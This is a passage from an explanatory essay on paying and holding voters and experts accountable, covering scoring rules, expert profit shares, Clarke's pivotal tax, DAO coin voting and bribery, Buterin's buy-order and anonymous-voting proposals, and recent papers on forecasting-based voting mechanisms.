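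The village also can't pay experts for changing its mind. In a prediction market, a trader earns more the further he moves the forecast towards the truth, and nothing if he has nothing to add. But if two of the village's experts expect it to end up with the same amount, they must expect the same pay, even if one's evidence overturns the plan and the other's confirms it. One way round this, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest, is to decide in advance how much each expert's information is likely to be worth and set the size of the share accordingly.

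There are exceptions if one expert can't influence the choice. Suppose the first expert sometimes knows for certain which option is best, and the village always follows him when he does. The village can then pay the second expert by Brier's formula in those cases, because her forecast can't affect the decision. Voters are seldom in this position, since votes are meant to affect the decision.

#### How large a share?

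An expert with a share gathers information only if his share of the expected gain is more than the information costs. If a survey costs $3 and would raise the village's expected result by $54, an expert with a 5 percent share expects to gain only $2.70 from it, so he won't pay for it.

*Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a decision-maker who doesn't know what information her experts could get or at what cost. She wants to limit how much less she could earn than she would if she knew this and controlled the experts. The best contract gives each of n experts 1/(n + 1) of the profit. A single expert gets half, and nine experts get a tenth each, which leaves her with a tenth. The guarantee is weak, because in the worst case she still loses n/(n + 1) of the profit that the best information would have made possible.

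Shares also expose experts to losses. Someone who learns that every option will lose money would rather drop out, and someone with no savings can't pay his part of a loss. These problems disappear if the decision-maker can always walk away without a gain or loss. The village can't, because it has already paid the deposit.

### Advisers who care what happens

The experts discussed so far cared only about their pay. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012) studied experts who also gain or lose from the decision itself, such as a division head whose influence will grow if the company develops a new product. He showed that to get honest forecasts from her, the company must pay her by a proper scoring rule and subtract whatever she gains from the decision.

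In the ditch example, this means charging the first neighbour $10 if they dig, so that he is indifferent to the decision, and adding a Brier score for his forecast of which way the ground slopes, so that honesty is strictly best for him. Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect what the expert is forecasting or whether anyone observes it, which is true of few policies. The neighbours, for example, must be able to find out the slope afterwards whether or not they dig.

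The group must also know what the ditch is worth to him. If it knows only roughly, he may lie, but Boutilier showed that the size of the lie is limited. Suppose the group pays him $100 times his Brier score, charges him $10 for digging, and digs if he puts the chance of good ground at 40 percent or more. If the ditch is worth $12 to him, digging leaves him $2 ahead. If he thinks the chance is 35 percent, he will say 40, because the lie lowers his expected payment by only 50 cents. If he thinks it is below 30 percent, the lie costs him more than $2, so he tells the truth. The group therefore makes a mistake only when he thinks the chance is between 30 and 40 percent, and in those cases the ditch costs the two neighbours at most $3 on average.

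The charge gives him a reason not to take part if he thinks she would dig without asking him. To make sure he does, she can pay him the $10 he gives up when they don't dig and charge him nothing when they do. This makes honest advice expensive. Boutilier recommends consulting experts whose interests are close to the decision-maker's, or small compared with hers.

Every voter is an expert of this kind, so a town using the rule would have to subtract what each option is worth to each voter, which is the information Clarke's tax was meant to reveal.

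### One decision under each payment

Suppose the villagers use the pivotal mechanism to decide whether to hold the fair, and the fair's profit or loss goes to everyone except one voter, who runs a food stall. The others think the fair has one chance in 14 of succeeding. That makes it worth −$30 to them, compared with −$10 for cancelling, so they report a net loss of $20 from holding it. The stallholder knows the real chance is 60 percent. She reports the $25 in sales that the fair would bring her, so the village holds the fair and she pays a tax of $20. The table compares this with what she would get from a Brier score for an honest forecast about the chosen option, or from a 5 percent stake in the others' result.

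| Payment to the stallholder | Fair succeeds | Fair fails | Average if the village holds the fair | Village cancels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 5% stake | $5 | −$2 | $2.20 | −$0.50 |
| Pivotal tax | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 | $0 |

The Brier score rewards her for stating the real probabilities. It doesn't depend on whether the fair was a good idea or whether her vote made it happen, and it would pay her more if the village cancelled. The stake rewards her for choosing the option that does best for the others, but it doesn't depend on her influence either. A villager with the same stake who voted against the fair would also collect $5 if it succeeded and lose $2 if it failed. If she was right about what the fair was worth on average, the stake gives her no extra reward for predicting how likely it was to fail.

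The pivotal tax gives her a reason to report honestly what the fair is worth to her. It is the only one of these payments that depends on whether she changed the decision, and it does not depend on what she knows or what happens afterward. Because the others were wrong about the fair, she paid $20 for a change that raised their expected result from −$10 to $44. If they had known the real chance, they would have chosen the fair without her, and she would have paid nothing.

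The tax does better than a 5 percent stake when the others are right. Suppose the chance of success really is one in 14 and the fair would bring the stallholder only $15 in sales. The village should cancel, because the fair would cost the others $20 more than cancelling. The $20 tax would stop her from pushing for the fair. With a 5 percent stake, the fair would cost her only $1 more than cancelling, so she would push for it to get the $15.

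Mezzetti's two-stage payments would in effect give her a 100 percent stake in the others' result, which would lead her to the right choice in both cases. But in the first case, where the fair was well worth holding, she would have a 40 percent chance of owing $40.

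## 2021 to 2026: making voters liable for how decisions turn out

Some organisations already give every voter a stake in the result. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money and its voting rules on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Members usually vote in proportion to the coins they own. If they make a bad decision, the coins lose value and every holder loses money.

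Vitalik Buterin argues in *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, that this isn't enough to make voters careful. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which many DAOs run. In an August 2021 essay, he writes that coin holders are accountable for their decisions collectively but not individually, because those who voted for a terrible decision that passes lose no more than those who voted against it.

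His forum post *Votes as buy orders* gives an example. An attacker wants 1,000 voters to pass a proposal that would bring him 20,000 points and cost each of them 100. Each voter has a 1 percent chance of being decisive, so each vote for the proposal costs every voter, including the one who casts it, 1 point on average. The attacker offers 5 points to anyone who votes for it. Each voter gains 4 points on average by accepting, so they all accept. The attacker pays 5,000 points and gains 20,000, while the proposal costs the voters 100,000.

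In general, if the proposal would cost each voter D and one vote has a chance p of deciding the result, any bribe above D × p is worth taking. One reply to the post pointed out that p depends on how close people expect the vote to be. That helps the attacker, because a voter who expects a landslide expects to lose almost nothing by selling her vote. Clarke's tax wouldn't stop him either. If he paid all 1,000 voters to report a large value for his proposal, none of them would be pivotal, so none would owe the tax, as with the two supporters of A who agreed to exaggerate.

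Most members of a DAO are enthusiasts, and Buterin expects them to refuse such an open offer, but an attacker can disguise the offer. Someone who borrows coins can vote with them and later return the same number, so he loses nothing if his vote destroys their value. An exchange can pay interest to customers who deposit their coins, then vote with those coins for whatever suits the exchange. Buterin thinks attacks have been rare because communities are close-knit, a few large holders coordinate with one another, and the markets for borrowing coins are small. He expects these protections to weaken.

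### Buying out the opponents

Buterin's remedy is to make a proposal's supporters promise to buy coins from its opponents. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal, a document in which developers suggest a change to Ethereum, traces a similar idea to his 2019 article *On Collusion*. Suppose coins cost $10 each when voting starts, and a member votes for a proposal with 50 of them.

1. She sets aside $400, enough to buy another 50 coins at 80 percent of the price, or $8 each.
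2. If the proposal fails, she gets her $400 back.
3. If it passes, the members who voted against it have a week in which they can sell coins to its supporters at $8.
4. If the price stays above $8, nobody wants to sell, and she gets her $400 back. If the price falls to $3, the opponents sell, and she loses $5 on each coin she has to buy, or up to $250.

In the bribery example, suppose each voter owns one coin worth 100 points, and the attack would make it worthless. A voter who expects everyone else to take the bribe can vote against the proposal and sell her coin for 80 points. The attacker would therefore have to offer each voter more than 80 points, or over 80,000 in total, to win a prize of 20,000.

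Buterin calls this a hybrid of voting and futarchy, Hanson's system of government by betting markets. Members can vote as they like on ordinary decisions, which hardly move the price, and supporters pay only if a decision turns out to be a disaster. An opponent only needs to vote against the proposal and sell if the price collapses, so nobody has to trust a market to predict the disaster.

One reply pointed out that an attacker can still take up to 20 percent of his opponents' money. Suppose a DAO's only asset is $10,000 in cash, so each of its 1,000 coins is worth $10. An attacker with 510 coins votes to pay himself some of the cash, and the owners of the other 490 coins vote against him.

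| | He takes $2,000 | He takes all $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash taken | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss on his own 510 coins | −$1,020 | −$5,100 |
| Loss on the 490 coins he has to buy at $8 | $0 | −$3,920 |
| His gain | **$980** | **$980** |

The buy orders limit the opponents' loss to $2 a coin, and he reaches that limit by taking a fifth of the cash.

Members who don't vote have no protection. If the attacker has 100 coins, the owners of 90 vote against him, and the owners of the other 810 don't vote, he can take the whole $10,000. He loses $1,000 on his own coins, pays $720 for the opponents' coins, and keeps $8,280, nearly all of it from people who didn't vote.

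A forum member called BnWng proposed making supporters buy coins above the old price instead of below it. Suppose coins cost $1,000 and a thief could steal at most $1,000 through a proposal. If supporters bid $1,100 a coin, the proposal passes only if they buy at least 10 coins, so a thief would overpay by at least as much as he could steal. Honest bidders profit if the proposal raises a coin's value to $1,200. But voting then becomes a kind of trading, and another member objected that a developer who owned 15 percent of the coins would have to sell them to vote against a proposal, and then buy them back.

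Buterin also considered making opponents post buy orders, which supporters could claim if the proposal failed. One reply showed how an attacker could exploit this. Every week, he proposes handing the project over to North Korea and votes for it with 1 percent of the coins. The proposal fails, which gives him a free right to sell coins to its opponents at $8 for the next week. This right is usually worth nothing, but if an unrelated crash takes the price to $6, he makes $2 a coin. If the opponents get tired of insuring him and stop voting, the proposal passes.

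A later reply suggested requiring less of opponents, or charging a fee of 1 percent of the money a proposal would hand out. Another suggestion was to let anyone bet that a proposal will fail, and to hold the vote only if someone accepts all the bets. Under any of these changes, supporters of a proposal that passes would still give its opponents free insurance against a fall in the price, whatever its cause. The group could pay supporters for this insurance, but a fair price is hard to work out.

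Buy orders also make voting more expensive. A member with $1,000 in coins needs another $800 to vote for anything, and many DAOs already have trouble getting members to vote. BnWng replied that free insurance would attract more voters, but conceded that they might not study the proposals any more than before.

### Destroying coins

For the most extreme cases, Buterin suggests destroying the coins of everyone who backed the harmful decision. A blockchain's users can copy its ledger and continue it under new rules, which is called a *fork*. After a ruinous vote, they could start a fork that leaves out the coins used to vote for the decision. Buterin cites the blockchain Hive, which split from another called Steem. Members who lent their coins to the attacker, or left them with an exchange that voted for him, would lose them too.

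Removing supporters' coins also compensates the other holders. If 300 of a DAO's 1,000 coins disappear, each remaining coin's share of the DAO rises from 1/1,000 to 1/700, a 43 percent increase. But supporters lose all the coins they voted with, whether the harm was moderate or enormous. Coins that never vote are safe, which gives careful members a reason not to vote. Buterin accepts that the method works only against truly extreme decisions.

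In the discussion of buy orders, a member named Pablo wanted to make confiscation part of normal voting. A DAO would write a constitution and hold votes on whether someone had broken it. Voters on the losing side would lose coins, and members who didn't vote would lose their rewards and voting power for three months. Others replied that this would give great influence to whoever voted first. An attacker would only need to convince people he would win, and they would vote for him to avoid the penalty.

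### Dividing a loss that nobody caused alone

A town that wanted to charge voters for a bad result would have to divide the loss among them. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 residents vote for a project, and it costs each resident $100, or $100,000 in total. The project would still have passed if any single supporter had voted against it.

| Rule | Each supporter owes | Town collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
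| Charge only decisive voters | $0 | $0 |
| Divide the loss among the supporters | $167 | $100,000 |
| Charge every supporter the whole loss | $100,000 | $60 million |

Charging only decisive voters has the same weakness as the pivotal tax after a landslide, in that nobody pays.

Like a rule that charges every supporter the whole loss, Zeckhauser's scheme for car accidents charges each person in full, but it charges everyone involved in a crash, however they drove. Applied to a vote, his scheme would charge all 1,000 residents $100,000 each, whichever way they voted. A resident with a 1 percent chance of being decisive would then lose $1,000 on average by voting for the project, which is the average harm her vote does. If only supporters pay, a vote for a project that is likely to pass anyway costs her nearly $100,000.

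Dividing the loss among the supporters is more practical, and it would stop Buterin's attacker. Once the harm was discovered, each voter who took his bribe would owe 100 points if all 1,000 had taken it, or about 200 if 501 had. However many votes he buys, the shares add up to the whole loss, so he would have to pay more than 100,000 points in bribes to gain 20,000.

It would also stop many good projects. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of gaining each resident $100 and a 10 percent chance of costing each of them $100, for an average gain of $80 each. A resident who joins 599 other supporters has a 10 percent chance of owing $167, or about $17 on average. Her vote has only a 1 percent chance of bringing her the $80, which is worth 80 cents. She is better off voting against the project, and if enough residents reason this way, the town gives up a project worth $80,000 on average.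 Buy orders reduce this problem because supporters pay nothing until the price has fallen by 20 percent.

The town could instead let supporters share the gains as well as the losses. If they split 5 percent of the result, each of the 600 would gain or lose about $8, for an average gain of about $7. But 5 percent of the harm in Buterin's example is only 5,000 points, which the attacker could cover from his 20,000. The supporters' share would have to be more than 20 percent to stop him.

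#### Luck, and voters who can't pay

Even a sensible vote sometimes turns out badly. If the project with a 90 percent chance of success fails, a supporter who had worked out the odds owes the same $167 as one who votes for everything. As with Mezzetti's payments, this risk would discourage cautious people. The town could excuse supporters who had good reasons, but it would have to find out what each of them knew before the vote.

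A single result is also weak evidence of a voter's judgement. Suppose one voter's choices succeed 90 percent of the time and another's 70 percent. Over ten decisions, the worse voter would average three failures, but the better voter has about a 7 percent chance of three or more. The worse voter has about a 15 percent chance of one failure or none. One of Buterin's suggestions would judge voters over many decisions. Members would vote with a reputation that they can't sell, which would grow when their decisions led to the results the group wanted and shrink when they didn't.

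Liability stops working when the loss is more than a voter can pay. Buterin described this limit in a Conversations with Tyler podcast interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Cryptoeconomics and Markets in Everything (Ep. 45)*. If he puts 70 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a scheme, the most it can do is take them. It can't send him to jail, and he can always switch to a new identity.

Suppose a voter would gain 20 ether from a proposal that has a 10 percent chance of costing the others 1,000. The proposal would cost them 100 on average, so the group should reject it. But if the voter can lose only his deposit of 70, he expects to lose 7, and he votes for it. The deposit would have to be more than 200 to deter him. Deposits that large would keep poorer members from voting.

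#### Who measures the result

The coin price is a convenient measure for a DAO, but it doesn't capture everything members want, and a week is a short time to judge a decision. One reply to Buterin's post gave the example of an oil company whose plan to move to sustainable energy could hurt it at first but help it in the long run. Supporters of such a plan might have to buy out its opponents before the benefits appeared.

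A town has no coin price to show how much a project gained or lost, so someone has to decide. Residents who would owe money for a loss have a reason to say there wasn't one. DAOs face the same problem when they rely on an *oracle*, a service that reports facts about the outside world to a blockchain. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), Buterin pointed out that if coin holders run the oracle, attacking it can't cost more than all its coins are worth. If those coins are worth $5 million and the oracle settles who owes $20 million, the people who owe the money would save by buying control of it.

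Buterin's essay suggests judging less often and later, when people know more. In one version, a community rewards public projects only after they have succeeded. People can buy a share in a project early to help fund it, and they receive part of the reward if the judges decide it worked. Investors who chose badly lose their money, and the judges don't have to predict anything.

### Forecasting first, then voting

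A group could also hold people accountable for their forecasts while leaving them free to vote for what they want. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, designed a mechanism that does both in turn. In their model, each member knows what every option is worth to her and may also know something about how the decision will affect outsiders, who have no vote.

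Suppose a fishing cooperative is deciding whether to build a harbour. The harbour would be worth $200 to the members in total, but the forecasts say that it would cost the villagers along the coast $300, so the cooperative should not build it. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The members forecast how each option would affect the outsiders, either in a prediction market or by betting against one another.
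2. They buy votes for the options at a price that rises with the square of the number, as in quadratic voting. The mechanism adds simulated voters, who buy votes as people with the villagers' interests would.
3. The mechanism draws an option at random, with odds that depend on the votes. Under the usual formula, an option that leads by one vote wins 73 percent of the time, and an option that leads by five wins 99 percent of the time. The mechanism shares out the money from the votes among the members.
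4. Once the effect on the outsiders is visible, the mechanism pays the members for their forecasts.

A member who wants the harbour might claim that it would do no harm. To prevent this, the mechanism makes false forecasts very expensive. For example, if it pays $50,000 times the Brier score, a member loses $10 on average by misstating a probability by one percentage point, and $40 by misstating it by two. Someone who would gain at most $10 from the harbour can't profit from misstating the probability by more than a point.

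A voter might also be tempted to vote for the option on which her forecasts will earn the most. To remove this motive, the mechanism divides each payment by the probability with which the option was chosen, as Chen and colleagues did for decision markets, so her votes don't change what she expects to earn from her forecasts. As in their scheme, the group will sometimes end up with an option it thinks is worse.

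Monroe and Waggoner prove that the loss from manipulation and random choice becomes small in large groups. Let T be the total value of the best option to members and outsiders, divided by the largest value any one member places on an option. With two options, the expected loss, as a fraction of the best result, is at most a constant times T^(−2/5). If T becomes 32 times as large, this limit falls to a quarter.

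The guarantee holds even though members shade both their forecasts and their votes in equilibrium, and the forecasts still end up very close to the truth. It assumes that members know one another's values. The designer must also know roughly how large those values are, so that the simulated voters buy sensible numbers of votes, and the cooperative must observe the effect on the villagers or a good substitute for it. With three or more options, the guarantee depends on further assumptions.

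The members' private information must concern only the outsiders. In the ditch example, the first neighbour knows how the ditch will affect another voter, and Monroe and Waggoner do not settle cases like this. The neighbours could treat that other voter as an outsider and take away her vote, but then a single voter would decide, and the guarantee is weak when one person's wishes make up much of the total.

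### Betting on the vote

Monroe and Waggoner's members already know what they want, but Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study voters who would have to do some work to find out. They draw a random sample of the population, as Green and Laffont did, but they also ask each member to predict the margin before voting. The members then vote, and the majority decides. Those who predicted accurately receive a generous payment, calculated with a proper scoring rule.

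The bet pays people for predicting how others will vote, but it also encourages them to learn how a decision would affect them, because people's mistakes are often similar. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a new bypass will send lorries down every side street, and many members of the sample believe it. A member who checks what the bypass would do to her own street learns that the article is wrong. That helps her predict how others who have checked will vote, so a large enough prize makes checking worth her time.

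Members stop studying when learning more about their own situation would no longer help them predict the margin. At that point, their remaining mistakes are individual rather than shared. Some of these mistakes lead people to vote for the bypass and others against it, and in a large sample they roughly cancel out.

Camara and colleagues prove two guarantees for these mechanisms. There is an equilibrium in which the group almost always makes the efficient decision, and in every equilibrium the group does at least as well as if it had chosen the option that looked best before anyone studied the options. They point out that ordinary voting doesn't guarantee the second result even in its best equilibrium. In a bad equilibrium, everybody votes for the option that looked best at the start, so the margin is easy to predict and nobody has a reason to study.

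These guarantees assume that each member can find out what the options are worth to her at some finite cost, and that the sponsor can spend as much as necessary. The simple version, which uses an ordinary majority vote, needs stronger assumptions. Members could also cheat by agreeing in advance to vote the same way, which would let them all know the margin and collect the prize.

The town can settle these bets on the day of the vote, so it doesn't need to wait years to measure how the project turns out. But a member who predicts the margin correctly receives the same payment whether she voted for a good project or a terrible one.

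### Paying representatives who never learn the answer

*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, October 2026), by two economists at the Cardano Foundation, applies a similar idea to paid representatives. Cardano is a blockchain whose coin holders can delegate their votes to people who study proposals for them. In the paper's model, a proposal is either good or bad, and representatives who work harder are more likely to find out which, and they also attract more delegated votes. Representatives care only about their pay and how much effort they spend, not about what the group decides.

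The blockchain can't observe whether a proposal was good, so the representatives' pay can depend only on how much they worked and who was on the winning side. Beccuti and Schneider show that this limits what pay can achieve. Suppose everyone initially gives a proposal a 70 percent chance of being good. Most representatives do so little work that they will accept it whatever they find. One works harder, and her findings are right 80 percent of the time. If they are unfavourable, the chance falls to 37 percent, and she should vote against the proposal.

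The other votes will be the same whatever she finds, so her findings don't affect what she would be paid for accepting or for rejecting. If one choice pays more, she will always make it. If both pay the same, she has no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either. No payment rule can therefore make honest voting strictly best in every situation.

A fixed budget is also a problem, because a larger committee has to spread it more thinly. Suppose the budget would pay for two representatives to become completely certain, and a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. If everyone on the committee does the same amount of work, Beccuti and Schneider's formula limits how often the committee can be right:

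| Representatives | Highest possible chance of the right decision |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 52.5% |

With 1,001 representatives, the committee does little better than a coin toss. If the same money went to two people, both would know the answer, and in this model they would also hold all the votes.

Beccuti and Schneider then compare two ways of dividing the budget. Paying representatives in proportion to their work gives them a reason to study, but not to vote as they think best, since their votes don't affect their pay. The other rule pays only those on the winning side, and only if that side includes more than half of the representatives. If everyone has worked equally hard, a representative who votes honestly has the best chance of being in the majority, because the others are trying to find the same answer. Under some conditions, this rule also leads representatives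 to work harder and decide better.

The weakness is the same one others found in Pablo's plan. If representatives expect each other to accept every proposal, each does best to accept too, and all are paid for ignoring what they know. Beccuti and Schneider acknowledge that such equilibria can exist alongside the honest one.

### Markets for decisions and secret ballots for goals

By 2026, Buterin had become more critical of voting with coins. In January, as The Block reported, he complained that people who have to make decisions every week lose interest and stop staying informed. On 2 February, he proposed a division of labour in a post on X. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin calls time on ‘vibes’ governance for Ethereum* quotes much of the post.

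One layer would make the decisions and work like a prediction market. Anyone could join, and "if you make good decisions you win money". Buterin calls this market a "decentralized executive". Another layer would set the group's goals and judge how well the market had served them. Its members would vote anonymously, and not with coins, because anyone could buy 51 percent of the coins and take over. *Vitalik Backs Anonymous Voting for Ethereum* (Cryptonews, 2026) adds that Buterin would also accept a central executive, as long as the voters could replace it.

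He had described an application the day before. A group of writers or artists would vote anonymously on whom to admit as new members. Speculators could buy coins linked to people they expected the group to admit. When the group admitted someone, it would use part of its income to buy and destroy some of that person's coins, raising the value of the rest. Speculators who spotted talent early would make money, but the members would have the final say.

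The proposal is close to Hanson's futarchy, with anonymous voters in place of the elected representatives. They can't be held individually accountable, because nobody knows how they voted. Buterin chose secret ballots so that voters can't sell their votes.

He recommends a system called MACI (Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), which keeps voters from proving how they voted. The attacker who offered 5 points for each vote could no longer check who had earned the money. The attacker could still offer everyone a payment if the proposal passed, and *MACI and group bribe attacks* calculates what this would cost him. Each voter loses 100 points if the proposal passes, and her ballot now affects her payment only by affecting the result, so she will vote for the proposal only if he promises her more than 100 points. Even if he approached only a bare majority of the 1,000 voters, he would have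 to promise them over 50,000 points in total to win a prize of 20,000. If the prize were 60,000, he could pay them and still come out ahead, although the voters would lose 100,000 points from the proposal.
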